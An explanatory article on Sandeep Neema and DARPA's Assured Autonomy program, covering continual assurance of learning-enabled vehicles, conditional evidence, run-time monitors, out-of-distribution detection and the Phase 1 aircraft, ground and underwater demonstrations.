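# Sandeep Neema on assuring learning-enabled autonomous systems

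## Who is Sandeep Neema, and why does he say learning systems need continual assurance?

Sandeep Neema is a computer scientist at Vanderbilt University. He works on cyber-physical systems (CPS), which are machines such as cars, aircraft and underwater vehicles in which software senses and controls physical processes. From July 2016 to September 2022 he was a program manager at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research agency of the US Department of Defense. There he started Assured Autonomy, a program to show that vehicles containing machine-learned parts are safe. Engineers use "assurance" to mean both justified confidence that a system will behave safely and the work of earning that confidence. Neema argues that this work has to continue for as long as a machine with learned parts operates, an approach known in the program as continual assurance.

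### Career

Neema studied electrical engineering at the Indian Institute of Technology in New Delhi and at Utah State University. He then did his doctorate at Vanderbilt from August 1997 to October 2000, according to the Institute for Software Integrated Systems' *Sandeep Neema* page. That institute, a Vanderbilt research centre founded in 1998, became his main workplace. Much of his research concerned model-based design, in which engineers build a precise model of a machine and use it to analyse and simulate the machine before building it.

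Before joining DARPA, Neema had worked on several of its programs while working at a university, according to the agency's 2016 biography of him. One was Adaptive Vehicle Make, which aimed to change how the military designs and manufactures vehicles. The institute won a two-year, $9.3 million contract in 2013 to develop design tools for the program, according to a news item on Vanderbilt University's *Sandeep Neema* page.

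DARPA program managers conceive, plan and oversee research and define its challenges and milestones, according to DARPA's *Program Managers*. Universities and companies, which DARPA calls performers, do the research under contract. For Assured Autonomy, Neema therefore framed the problem and set the program's direction, while the funded teams developed the algorithms and tools and ran the vehicle trials. Most program managers stay for less than five years, but Neema stayed for six. DARPA's *Dr. Sandeep Neema* (2022) also credits him with programs on engineering design and on combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning.

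Vanderbilt made Neema a professor of computer science in August 2020, while he was still at DARPA. János Sztipanovits, who founded the Institute for Software Integrated Systems, directed it until 2022. A five-member council then took over governing the institute. Vanderbilt University's *Executive Council established to lead engineering institute* names Neema as its chair, who serves a three-year term and is also the institute's director. Sztipanovits still described him as director in May 2026, in Capps (2026), *János Sztipanovits*. In September 2026 Vanderbilt renamed the institute the Institute for Convergent Software Integrated Systems, or ICONS. Neema's profile on the institute's site, *Sandeep Neema*, also lists professorships in computer science and in electrical and computer engineering.

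### Two ways to brake a car

Neema (2017) used two braking systems to explain the problem in *Assured Autonomy*, a briefing for prospective bidders. In manual brake-by-wire, the driver presses a pedal, a sensor turns the movement into an electrical signal, and a controller commands the brakes. The automated version avoids collisions without waiting for the driver. A camera feeds a trained neural network that recognises what lies ahead, and an adaptive controller learns how the car responds. According to Neema, engineers can provide safety assurance for the manual system but not for the automated one.

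The network and the adaptive controller are learning-enabled components (LECs), parts whose behaviour comes from training on data. A cyber-physical system with at least one LEC is a learning-enabled system.

For the manual brakes, engineers can write an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim to the evidence for it. The top claim might be that pressing the pedal always slows the car. Lower claims would cover the pedal sensor, the controller and the brakes, and each would rest on tests or other engineering data. Better still, they can model the whole system, run simulations, and use formal verification, a mathematical proof that the design has a stated property in every case the model covers. Neema told the bidders that the validity of such a case depends only on how accurate the models are and how much the tests cover. He added that the method works only for non-learning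 systems in well-characterised environments.

### What learned components take away

In the program's announcement, DARPA (2017) quoted Neema as saying that assurance has historically come from following rigorous safety standards during development and then demonstrating compliance through tests. He said those standards were meant mainly for systems with a human in the loop and rest on the assumption that systems, "once deployed, do not learn and evolve."

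The adaptive brake controller violates that assumption, but the vision network need not, because a manufacturer can freeze it before the car leaves the factory. Freezing every component would prevent learning in service, but it would not solve the whole problem.

Neema's later reasons also apply to frozen networks. He presented them at a panel on 28 January 2021 (his slides are misdated 2020). The panel's slides appear in *Should You Rely on That AI?* (2021), from ARLIS, a University of Maryland laboratory for intelligence and security research. His bluntest line was "Data is the specification!" A programmer can check an ordinary brake controller's code against a written requirement. But nobody has written a rule for what a pedestrian looks like in pixels, so the training images serve as the specification, and they don't define what counts as a pedestrian in cases they leave out.

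The uncertainty is therefore hard to characterise. Neema warned that a learned component has undefined behaviours near the regions where it behaves well. A network can label one picture correctly and mislabel another that looks almost the same to a person.

He also called classical notions of test coverage meaningless for these components. In ordinary software, a tester can count how many of the program's branches the tests have run. A typical vision network performs much the same arithmetic on every image, so running all of it on one image reveals very little about how it will handle the next. Neema added that both the system and its environment change over time, so a test result can go out of date.

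### How many miles would testing take?

A developer could measure a vehicle's safety on the road without examining how it works inside, as insurers do with human drivers. On a 2017 slide, Neema wrote that this would take 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion, citing a RAND Corporation report that contains several calculations.

In the United States in 2013, human drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock used that rate as the benchmark in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They asked how many miles a driverless fleet would have to cover without a death before a tester could be 95% confident that its death rate was no higher.

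Let F be the chance of a fatality in any one mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ, which for so small an F is very nearly e^(−Fn). The tester needs n large enough that a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would get through with a clean record only 5% of the time:

e^(−Fn) = 0.05

n = −ln(0.05) / F = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour covers about 22 million miles a year, so the test would take 12.5 years.

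The 11 billion miles answer a harder question. Here the fleet may have fatal crashes, and the tester must show that it is better than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock supposed that its true death rate, λ, was 20% below the human rate, H, or 0.872 per 100 million miles. They wanted 95% confidence, which limits the risk of declaring an improvement that does not exist. They also wanted 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. With the standard values for those two levels the formula is:

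n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))² ≈ 11.3 billion miles

Over that distance a fleet with the lower rate would cause about 99 deaths, and human drivers about 124. The test has to be that long because random variation can easily hide a difference of 25 deaths. The formula for the required distance divides by the square of the gap between the two rates, so demonstrating a small improvement takes an extremely long test.

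| What the test must show about fatalities | Miles | Years for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, with no death during the test | 275 million | 12.5 |
| 20% better, 50% power | 5 billion | 225 |
| 20% better, 80% power | 11 billion | about 500 |
| 5% better, 80% power | 215 billion | nearly 10,000 |

Neema therefore quoted a figure about forty times the minimum. He did not explain his dollar figure on the slide. It comes to roughly 55 cents a mile, but Kalra and Paddock counted only miles and years, not costs. The choice of figure matters little for his purpose, since few developers could wait even 12.5 years before a first sale. Kalra and Paddock added that verifying a change in performance would take many millions of further miles, which is awkward for software that its makers keep improving.

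However, the time required depends on the size of the fleet. With 10,000 cars, driving the 275 million miles would take about six and a half weeks, and the 11 billion about five years. A company that already has thousands of cars in service can collect this evidence, but only after the public has taken the risk. Kalra and Paddock put the failure-free distance much lower for more common events, at 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes. They concluded that test-driving alone cannot supply enough evidence about deaths and injuries. The blog post *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles* criticizes commentators for stretching this into a claim that nobody can test driverless cars at all.

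Airliners must meet a much stricter target, with critical systems allowed to fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion hours. One aircraft would have to fly for some 115,000 years to show this by testing. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain that regulators certify aircraft without such testing because the design work already gives strong reasons to believe that no dangerous faults remain. If engineers are 95% confident that none remain, they estimate, n hours of testing without failure support a prediction of about 10n more failure-free hours. Without such prior confidence, n failure-free hours give only even odds of getting through another n.

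Developers arrive at a neural network's behaviour by experiment, and its inner workings are opaque, so engineers may not be able to claim the tenfold bonus. This connects the two halves of Neema's argument, because long road tests become necessary when engineers no longer understand the design well enough to do without them. Bloomfield and Rushby are not entirely independent of Neema, however, because the neuro-symbolic program he began at DARPA supported their work.

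Simulation can easily add test miles, but DARPA said in its announcement that it offers very little confidence about rare, high-consequence events, which matter most here.

### Conditional evidence

Neema proposes accepting weaker evidence for learning-enabled systems and tracking the assumptions it depends on. On a 2017 slide headed "Key Insight", he assigned ordinary evidence (E) to non-learning systems and conditional evidence (E′) to learning-enabled ones. Conditional evidence comes from design-time work and is valid only while stated assumptions about the system and its surroundings hold.

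Suppose engineers find that the braking network detects obstacles at 60 metres in dry daylight, and they record the result with those conditions. While the car drives, a monitor checks whether the conditions still hold. In fog they do not, so the result no longer supports the claim that the car will stop in time. A guard can then slow the car or hand over to a simpler controller, and the assurance case can be updated to show lower confidence. Assurance given at the factory is therefore provisional and has to be rechecked as the car operates.

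Under this scheme, the people who verify the design must also list the conditions the monitors need to watch. Neema told bidders that the design-time teams might supply those conditions to the teams building the monitors. Because such a list can include only what someone has thought of, he also asked for monitors that detect when incoming data as a whole has drifted from the training data. These can catch fog even if nobody listed it.

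Others were proposing similar ideas, to which Neema added a program with funding and milestones. His slides quoted a 2015 Pentagon strategy report that called for a fundamental change in how the military tests autonomous systems. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) proposed "continuous incremental assurance" for systems that change quickly. Workshop notes from the CRA (2020), a US association for computing research, call for verification throughout a system's life. Where nobody can verify that a system is safe enough, the notes add, a run-time framework may have to bound its behaviour. They mention Assured Autonomy as one of the efforts under way.

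### Goals in place of prescribed processes

A process-based standard prescribes which documents developers write, which reviews they hold and which tests they run. An inspector checks that they complied and infers that the product is safe. Neema prefers the goal-based approach, in which developers state what the vehicle must achieve and may use any relevant evidence. For the automated brakes, the goal might be that the car stops before it reaches an obstacle. A proof about the controller, a simulation of the road and a monitor's current reading can all support that claim.

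This approach suits learning systems because the goal can stay fixed while the software changes. After retraining the network, engineers can see which evidence no longer applies and replace it. A certificate that the original team followed the right procedure wouldn't show them what to replace. The drawback is that assessors must judge an argument, which takes more skill than checking compliance with a list.

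Neema has kept to this position. In 2021 he showed the panel essentially the same architecture as in 2017, with its conditional evidence, monitors and guards. In April 2023, about half a year after leaving DARPA, he gave a talk in Yokohama on assured autonomy and the car industry. His abstract (Neema, 2023) repeats the 2017 announcement's sentences on goal-oriented assurance almost word for word, without the references to the military. The announcement had presented those sentences as DARPA's description of his view, not as quotations, so their use in his own abstract confirms that the view was his. The abstract gives no results from the program.

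The standards have changed since 2017. The CRA notes list new guidance for autonomous systems, including UL 4600 and ASTM F3269-17. The talk abstract *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace* reports that aviation authorities have released guidance on certifying systems with machine learning, because existing standards often did not fit them. But in May 2024, a speaker at a US Department of Transportation workshop still described conventional safety engineering and machine learning as fundamentally incompatible in places (*Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Safety Assessment*, 2024).

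### Can anyone write the goals, and who assures the monitors?

Neema wants explicit goals, yet he also says that for learned components the data is the specification. If nobody can specify what the network should do, it is fair to doubt that anyone can do so for the car. Greg Zacharias, then chief scientist of the Pentagon's office for operational testing, said on the same 2021 panel that the difficulty of specifying requirements for behaviour was one of the main problems in testing autonomous systems. Bloomfield and Rushby think that stating the assumptions about a system's environment is often the hardest and most error-prone part of engineering the system, with or without machine learning.

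The best reply is to write the goal for the whole vehicle rather than for the network. Bloomfield and Rushby, following the software engineer Michael Jackson, say requirements should mostly describe the changes a system is meant to make in the world. "Stop before reaching the obstacle" is such a requirement, and engineers can measure whether a vehicle meets it on a test track without defining an obstacle in pixels.

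This works well for braking, where success depends on distance and speed, but less well where good behaviour is a matter of judgement. One example Neema gave bidders was an autonomous ship that had to obey the international rules for avoiding collisions at sea. A written rulebook is a better start than most designers get, but those rules also rely on the seamanship of the person in command. The reply also does not address the assumptions. A perfectly clear goal does not help if the engineers failed to notice that their evidence depended on, say, a clean camera lens.

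A monitor is also software that can fail, and Zacharias noted that real-time monitoring systems need testing of their own. The problem is harder for vehicles, because a monitor has to perceive the road to check whether it is clear. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that guards for such systems are difficult to build without using machine learning for perception. An engineer who adds a learned monitor to a learned component may therefore have two components to worry about.

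Bloomfield and Rushby propose layers of guards. The first guard may use some machine learning if a simpler guard monitors it, and so on down to a guard that engineers can build and verify by conventional methods. The worked example in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) is stricter and allows machine learning in a sensor but not in the guards, because guards need more assurance than the sensor does and learned parts might make the guards' behaviour impossible to verify.

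Layering reduces how much anyone has to trust the learned parts, and how much it helps depends on whether a simple measurement is enough to recognise danger. It often is in the braking car, where a radar can trigger the brakes whenever something solid is closer than the stopping distance, without identifying it. But this guard may also brake hard for a metal sign above the road, with traffic close behind. Telling the sign from a stopped lorry requires better perception, which engineers usually get from a trained network.

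## What did the Assured Autonomy program set out to do, and what did it achieve?

Assured Autonomy was Neema's attempt to turn continual assurance into working tools and try them on real vehicles. The schedule Neema showed bidders in 2017 ran from May 2018 to April 2022, in phases of 18, 15 and 15 months. Teams would build prototypes in Phase 1, scale them up in Phase 2, and mature and integrate them in Phase 3, with a demonstration at the end of each phase.

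DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) lists program funding of $15.7 million for fiscal year 2018 and $17.5 million for 2019, and a request for $25.6 million for 2020. The stated goal had also changed slightly by then. In 2017 Neema wanted to guarantee safety properties in "adversarial" environments, but the budget document refers to "uncertain" ones. That is an easier goal, because an adversary deliberately looks for inputs that make a system fail.

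### Four technical areas

Neema divided the program into four technical areas. The first, design for assurance, covered the tools engineers use to model, verify, simulate and test systems with learned parts before a vehicle runs. The second, assurance monitoring and control, covered software on the vehicle, including learning algorithms that respect safety limits and monitors that detect unfamiliar data. The third, dynamic assurance, required teams to express assurance cases in a form a computer could re-evaluate during operation. The fourth supplied the vehicles, simulators and test problems.

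Suppose the platform team supplies an aircraft that must taxi along the centre line of a runway. The design team proves that the aircraft stays near the line as long as the camera network's estimate of its position is off by less than a metre. It passes the proof and the one-metre condition to the dynamic assurance team, which uses them to support the claim that the aircraft stays on the runway. The monitoring team uses the same condition to build software that detects signs of larger errors. During taxiing, the monitor's readings feed into the assurance case, and confidence in the claim falls when the condition looks doubtful. The platform team installs all of this on the aircraft and tests by experiment whether the assurance is justified.

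Neema barred companies with platform contracts from working in the other three areas, so that evaluators would not be testing their own tools. He planned for two platforms, to show that the methods worked on more than one kind of vehicle. Boeing and Northrop Grumman provided them, and Neema told Inside Defense that Boeing's would include a modified Cessna. An Army ground vehicle later became the third platform.

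Neema's January 2021 slides, in the ARLIS collection, show who did what. Collins Aerospace worked with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota, while HRL Laboratories worked with Carnegie Mellon University. Other participants included the University of California, Berkeley, the University of Pennsylvania, Imperial College, Galois and SGT. Vanderbilt, Neema's own university, worked in all three technology areas. HRL is listed both as a developer of verification tools and, alongside the Army, under the ground vehicle, so the separation between developers and evaluators seems to have been looser there.

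### The 2017 targets

Neema gave bidders a table of targets "for illustration purposes" and asked them to propose measures suited to their own methods.

| Measure | Starting point | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of system that tools can verify | 10+ dimensions, no learned components | 20 dimensions, 1–2 learned components | 40 dimensions, 2–4 learned components | 100 dimensions, 4–6 learned components |
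| Monitoring overhead | Not applicable | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Conditional evidence in a dynamic assurance case | Not applicable | 10 items | 100 items | 1,000 items |
| Physical trials needed for assurance | 10,000–100,000 | 0.1 times as many | 0.01 times as many | 0.001 times as many |

A dimension is one of the quantities that describe the system's state, such as its speed or heading. Verification quickly gets harder as the number of dimensions grows. If each quantity could take only ten values, 20 dimensions would allow 10²⁰ combinations and 100 dimensions would allow 10¹⁰⁰. Checking that many one at a time is impossible, so verification tools have to analyze whole regions of states at once. Neema also wanted the learned components to become more complex in each phase.

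Monitoring overhead is the extra load that monitors put on the vehicle's computing resources, compared with their normal use. The overhead matters because a small vehicle has little computing power or battery to spare.

The target for physical trials is the most ambitious. The number required would fall from 10,000–100,000 to 1,000–10,000 after Phase 1, then to 100–1,000, and finally to 10–100. So few trials can prove little by themselves, as the earlier calculation for failure-free driving shows.

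If a vehicle passes 10,000 trials without failing, the highest failure rate plausible at 95% confidence is about 0.03%. For 100 trials it is about 3%, and for 10 it is about 26%. A vehicle that fails one time in four would have about a 1 in 18 chance of passing all ten trials. Most of the confidence would therefore have to come from proofs, simulations and monitors, and the trials would mainly be used to check that the models behind them match the real vehicle. The program could not meet this target unless the work in the other areas succeeded.

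Neema used the example of an autonomous ship to show how the test problems would grow with each phase. In Phase 1 the ship would learn to recognise other vessels and follow the collision rules. In Phase 2 it would learn tactics for pursuing an evasive vessel. In Phase 3, the only phase with a planned physical demonstration, it would learn how both vessels move.

### What the teams demonstrated in Phase 1

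The program had machines moving on the ground by the end of Phase 1. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (29 January 2020) describes work on an aircraft, an off-road vehicle and an underwater vehicle.

Boeing set the problem of taxiing, in which an aircraft had to follow a centre line and avoid obstacles, as an unmanned aircraft would at an airfield or on a carrier's deck. The Berkeley team developed VerifAI, a toolkit that uses formal models and specifications to design and analyse systems with learned parts. The researchers also developed an "eyes-closed" safety kernel, which detects an abnormal input and selects a safe response. They tried the technology in simulation and on a small test aircraft.

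During the live exercise, the software detected an obstacle and the aircraft went around it. When noise or an obstruction spoiled the camera image, the software detected the problem and stopped the aircraft until it could safely continue. DARPA credits Berkeley, Collins and SGT with the demonstration but does not describe SGT's part. Neema's 2021 map places SGT in the work on assurance cases.

Collins and its partners built a run-time assurance architecture for Boeing's taxiing system. Its monitors can take control away from a learned component. The abstract of *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020) presents the architecture as an answer to the problem that current methods cannot verify or certify aircraft systems with learned components. In a demonstration, the team gave a learned component a simulated defect, and the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe,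 according to the team's page on the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, the program's public website for its software. This was a fair first test, but the people who planted the defect knew what the monitors had to catch.

HRL Laboratories worked with the Army's Ground Vehicle Systems Center on a Polaris MRZR, a light off-road military vehicle. HRL's tools used mathematical reasoning to find circumstances in which a neural network would be unsafe to use. The researchers then simulated those circumstances to confirm that they led to unsafe behaviour, which is a useful check because a warning derived from a model can be wrong about the vehicle.

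The real MRZR had to follow a planned path and steer around obstacles. It used lidar, which measures distances with laser light and produces a cloud of points. HRL's learned software sorted the points into ground and not-ground, so that whatever stuck up from the ground counted as an obstacle. According to DARPA, HRL verified certain mathematical correctness properties of this software, which performed significantly better than a baseline system. DARPA does not name the properties or give the scores.

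HRL also wrote computer-checked safety proofs about mathematical models of the learned components. These proofs are evidence of the vehicle's safety only if it behaves much as the models do, so a monitor measured how far it departed from them.

Vanderbilt and Pennsylvania worked with Northrop Grumman on an underwater vehicle for inspecting seafloor infrastructure. It navigated along a set path without a prior map of the area. Vanderbilt supplied ALC, a toolchain for designing, training and verifying systems with learned components. The vehicle navigated safely with only basic mission guidance, where operators would previously have written detailed instructions. It also did in one mission what would normally take several, using significantly less time and energy.

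These gains are mostly in efficiency. A vehicle can finish a survey faster because its learned software surveys well, whether or not anyone has strong grounds to believe it is safe. The aircraft tests are better evidence for the program's central idea because researchers disturbed the system's inputs and the assurance software changed what the aircraft did.

DARPA gives few numbers, even for the aircraft. It does not state how many runs the teams made, how many hazards the monitors missed or how often they raised false alarms. False alarms matter as much as misses in taxiing, because a monitor that stopped the aircraft every few seconds would pass the blocked-camera test but be unusable at a busy airport.

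Neema was cautious about the results, telling DARPA's writers that important work remained "before these technologies become eligible for real-world deployment." He said Phase 2 would focus on maturing and scaling the tools, covering more hazards, coping with changes in the environment and choosing better responses when something went wrong.

### Did the program meet its targets?

The 2017 schedule called for a Phase 2 demonstration and a final "capstone" demonstration. Comparable public accounts of these demonstrations are hard to find, and DARPA's page on Neema's program describes its aims and links to the tools but includes no test results. By 9 May 2022, the Pentagon's operational-testing office listed William Martin, not Neema, as project lead, so the handover came at least four months before Neema left DARPA and close to the planned end of the program. The listing gives no reason for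 the change.

| Target for the end of Phase 3 | Nearest public result |
|---|---|
| Verify systems with 100 dimensions and 4–6 learned components | HRL verified properties of its lidar software in Phase 1; no public figure found for dimensions or number of components |
| Keep monitoring overhead to 10% | Monitoring software worked on a taxiing aircraft in Phase 1; no public overhead figure found |
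| Handle 1,000 items of conditional evidence | Teams released tools for building assurance cases and estimating risk during operation; no public count found |
| Cut physical trials to a thousandth | No public count found of trials with or without the tools |

The missing figures do not mean that the teams failed, because Neema offered the targets as illustrations and the teams may have worked to different measures. But the public accounts do not show how far the methods scaled, and scaling was the main purpose of the later phases.

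### The tools and the competition

The program kept its promise to release tools. Its Assured Autonomy Tools Portal lists about 25, including VerifAI and Vanderbilt's design studio. Eight entries are listed under formal verification and one under confidence estimation and monitoring, though some of the integrated tools also produce monitors. A 2021 description on the portal says that the design studios come with documentation, worked examples and video demonstrations, and that users reach them through a managed login. The portal was still online in September 2026.

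Later use of the tools is better evidence of their value than a website, which can stay online after people lose interest in what it offers. Vanderbilt's neural network verifier, NNV, received an update in January 2026, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Neural Network Verification Software Tool*. The community wiki Robotistry cites VerifAI, Scenic and OVERT, all from the program's collection, as examples of cutting-edge work on verifying autonomous systems. Scenic is a programming language for describing the surroundings where a robot or car will operate, and OVERT helps verify systems that neural networks control.

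The program's own summary in *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)* also lists a community of researchers, safety workshops, and a neural network verification competition, VNN-COMP, as results. Research groups in the competition run their verifiers on a shared set of networks and properties. This makes claims about speed and scale easier to compare, because developers can otherwise choose the examples on which their own tool does well.

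Taylor Johnson, a Vanderbilt computer scientist whose group develops NNV, co-founded the competition, according to Johnson's CV. NNV took part in 2020, 2021, 2023 and 2024, according to Johnson's slides, which also list several startups and a MATLAB verification library as examples of technology transfer from neural network verification research. Assured Autonomy deserves only part of the credit for any of this. Johnson also credits many other funders, including the US National Science Foundation, the Air Force and Toyota, and had worked on verifying machine learning since about 2016, before the program began.

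### Use by the military and regulators

The briefing charts include a plan to release the toolbox through the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the Pentagon's central office for adopting AI. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office has since replaced it. In CSIS's *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), Matt Turek, a deputy director of the DARPA office that ran Assured Autonomy, said the new office gives DARPA a natural place to send finished research. His examples included tools for detecting manipulated media and for defending AI against deliberate attacks. It is unclear whether the Assured Autonomy toolbox also went to the new office.

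Boeing (2025) reports that a single-engine Cessna taxied on a runway at a NASA site in California while engineers sent it commands from a trailer and the pilots mostly kept their hands off the controls. According to Warwick's *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety*, Boeing demonstrated machine-learning systems for taxiing and runway safety with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency to help establish what regulators should require of safety-related AI. The company, the task and the make of aircraft all match the DARPA work, but neither account connects this work to DARPA's, so the resemblance doesn't show that regulators have adopted the program's methods.

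In *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023) offer one explanation of why good tools might not reach practice. They credit the program with advancing formal methods and run-time monitoring, but argue that the research community has not worked out where such methods belong in the wider process of specifying, building, buying and maintaining a system, so nobody can systematically identify the gaps. They also point out that no framework exists for judging how thorough the techniques are or how they compare. An official deciding whether to buy a vehicle might receive a proof about its neural network and the results of a thousand simulated runs, but have no agreed way to tell which hazards neither covers.

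DARPA's Peter Highnam had made a similar point about the whole field in an interview with Breaking Defense (2020), about six months after the agency announced Phase 1. "There is no discipline of AI systems yet," he said. He would not yet trust a life to an autonomous system's decisions without humans involved.

The program's design partly answers Ellis and colleagues. Neema required the design tools to fit into engineers' existing workflows, and he assigned the dynamic assurance teams to combine everyone's evidence into one case, which would show the official which claims have support. But his plan had no technical area for the people who write a vehicle's requirements or decide whether to accept it. Ellis and colleagues try to help them by placing each technique at a stage of the "V-model", a standard plan of engineering work that pairs design steps with tests. They put safer learning methods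 under development, performance testing under acquisition, and run-time monitoring under sustainment, when the vehicle is in service.

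## How do the monitors, toolchain and dynamic assurance cases work?

Teams that Neema funded built software for designing learning-enabled systems, monitoring them in operation and updating their assurance cases. Vanderbilt's team tried to combine all three in one engineering process. Karsai's *Tools for Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* describes its plan to verify learned components wherever possible, monitor how well they perform, and write the safety argument formally enough for a computer to re-evaluate it.

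### An underwater vehicle in the ALC toolchain

*Fault-Adaptive Autonomy in Systems with Learning-Enabled Components* (Stojcsics, Boursinos and colleagues, 2021) describes a small underwater vehicle developed in simulation with Vanderbilt's ALC toolchain and a model of the commercial BlueROV2. The vehicle has to follow a pipeline along the seafloor, which means finding the pipe with sonar, avoiding obstacles and keeping going if one of its six thrusters weakens.

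In *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Karsai, Koutsoukos and colleagues describe how engineers start by modeling the system as a block diagram of sonars, learned components, controllers and thrusters. The toolchain then generates skeleton code to connect these parts. The engineers also model the surroundings so that they can vary the vehicle's operating conditions.

An engineer then collects data by choosing which conditions to vary, and the toolchain runs the simulations and stores the results. To train a network that diagnoses thruster faults, Stojcsics and colleagues simulated 349 missions with healthy and weakened thrusters. Each mission supplied 280 seconds of usable data at one reading a second, for a total of about 98,000 readings.

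The team trained the network on 80% of the readings and kept the rest to calibrate the network's monitor. The network takes in 13 numbers: the command sent to each of the six thrusters, each thruster's rotation speed, and the commanded change of heading. Its output is one of 22 diagnoses, such as a particular thruster running at 60–70% of its normal efficiency.

The next step is formal verification with Vanderbilt's verifier, NNV. It takes a set of possible inputs and calculates, layer by layer, a region containing every output the network could produce from them. Combined with the vehicle's equations of motion, this gives a region containing every position the vehicle could reach. If that region does not touch an obstacle, no input in the set can cause a collision. The region is often slightly too large, so the calculation may give a false warning, but it cannot miss a collision that is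 possible in the model.

Karsai and colleagues used this method to show that Northrop Grumman's underwater vehicle would not hit an obstacle within one control step. This result is narrow, since a vehicle can be safe for one step and still be on course to hit something later. The calculations can also be slow. Checking whether an image classifier with 138 million parameters was robust to a tiny disturbance took about ten minutes on one processor core.

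The results go into the assurance case, which the toolchain displays as a tree. The lowest goals point directly to evidence, such as a proof, the distance the vehicle strayed from its ideal path, or how often the pipe was in view. Engineers choose how to combine the goals. For example, they might accept a claim if three of its four supporting goals hold.

The toolchain records which settings, data and network versions produced each result, and engineers can rerun any step. If a batch of simulations used the wrong sonar settings, they can trace which networks they trained on it and which claims depend on those networks.

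After deployment, monitors run alongside the learned components. On the simulated BlueROV2, one monitor checks whether the sonar data resemble the training data. When the two start to differ, the vehicle slows to its minimum speed. If they differ more, it stops using the sonar data to estimate the pipe's position. It returns to full speed once the sonar data look normal again.

### How a monitor recognises unfamiliar inputs

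Vanderbilt's monitors detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, meaning those unlike the training data. They use conformal prediction, a statistical method that compares each new input with examples set aside before deployment.

Engineers first need a strangeness score. One way to get it is to train a second network to compress images and rebuild them. This network usually rebuilds familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the error can serve as the score. The engineers then score n calibration inputs, which come from the same conditions as the training data. For each new input, the monitor calculates:

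p = (number of calibration inputs at least as strange + 1) / (n + 1)

Suppose two of 99 calibration images are at least as strange as the new one. The new image then ranks third strangest out of 100, so p = (2 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 0.03. If the new image came from the same conditions as the others, it would be equally likely to take any rank, so a p-value of 0.03 or less would occur no more than 3% of the time.

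This limit on false alarms holds even if the strangeness score is poor, but a poor score makes the monitor miss more unfamiliar inputs.

Even so, a 3% false alarm rate is too high for a camera that takes 20 images a second, since it would mean a false alarm roughly every two seconds. Vanderbilt's monitors therefore combine several p-values, so that a run of strange images counts for far more than a single one. The monitor calculates εp^(ε−1) for each p-value, where ε is a number between 0 and 1, and multiplies the results together. With ε = 0.5, ten p-values of 0.5 give a product of about 0.03, while ten p-values of 0.03 give about 40,000. The monitor averages the product over all values of ε and uses this average to decide when to raise an alarm.

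### An early test in simulated rain

Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested this method on an emergency braking system in CARLA, a driving simulator. They left the two added 1s out of the p-value formula, which makes almost no difference with 2,040 calibration images.

The simulated car travelled at 90–100 km/h towards a stationary car about 100 metres ahead, and a network estimated the distance from camera images. Cai and Koutsoukos trained the network with the simulator's rain setting between 0 and 20 on a scale of 100. They then ran 200 episodes, and the rain exceeded the training range in 92 of them. The rain affected only the images, not the car's grip, but it still caused accidents. In one episode the distance estimate was wrong by almost 11 metres and the car crashed.

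They compared two strangeness scores. One was the reconstruction error described above. For the other, they trained a network to place familiar images close to a single point and measured how far each new image fell from it. These are the fastest settings that gave no false alarms when the monitor combined 10 or 20 p-values:

| Strangeness score | p-values combined | Heavy-rain episodes missed | Average delay | Computing time per image |
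|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 10 | 0 of 92 | 0.93 s | 37 ms |
| Reconstruction error | 20 | 0 of 92 | 0.92 s | 75 ms |
| Distance from a point | 10 | 0 of 92 | 0.89 s | 2 ms |
| Distance from a point | 20 | 0 of 92 | 0.66 s | 2 ms |

Other settings gave one or two false alarms in the 108 familiar episodes. Images arrived every 50 milliseconds, too fast for the reconstruction detector when it used 20 p-values. The quickest detector in the table was fast enough, but a car at 95 km/h travels about 18 metres during that detector's average delay.

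The record of no false alarms covers very little driving. Cai and Koutsoukos describe an example episode that lasted seven seconds, and 108 episodes of that length total less than 13 minutes. They also searched for thresholds that kept the average delay below 25 images. If they used the same 200 episodes for that search, the results will look somewhat better than they would on new episodes.

Researchers have since developed and compared many other detectors. *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE* (Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues, 2021) presents one that also identifies which feature of an image probably made it unfamiliar. *A Unified Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares nine detectors on simulated and real driving images, using three kinds of weather and four kinds of deliberate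 attack. Distance-based detectors performed best overall, while reconstruction-based ones were less reliable. This fits the earlier result, in which the distance score was quicker to compute and detected heavy rain sooner.

### Wrong answers on familiar inputs

An OOD monitor checks whether an input is unfamiliar but not whether the network's answer is correct, so its main failure is missing a wrong output on an input that resembles the training data.

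*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a network that recognises traffic signs. Developers may choose the training settings that give the best overall score and get a network that has not learned one particular sign. A monitor that measures only how familiar an image is may raise no alarm when that sign appears, because the image looks ordinary.

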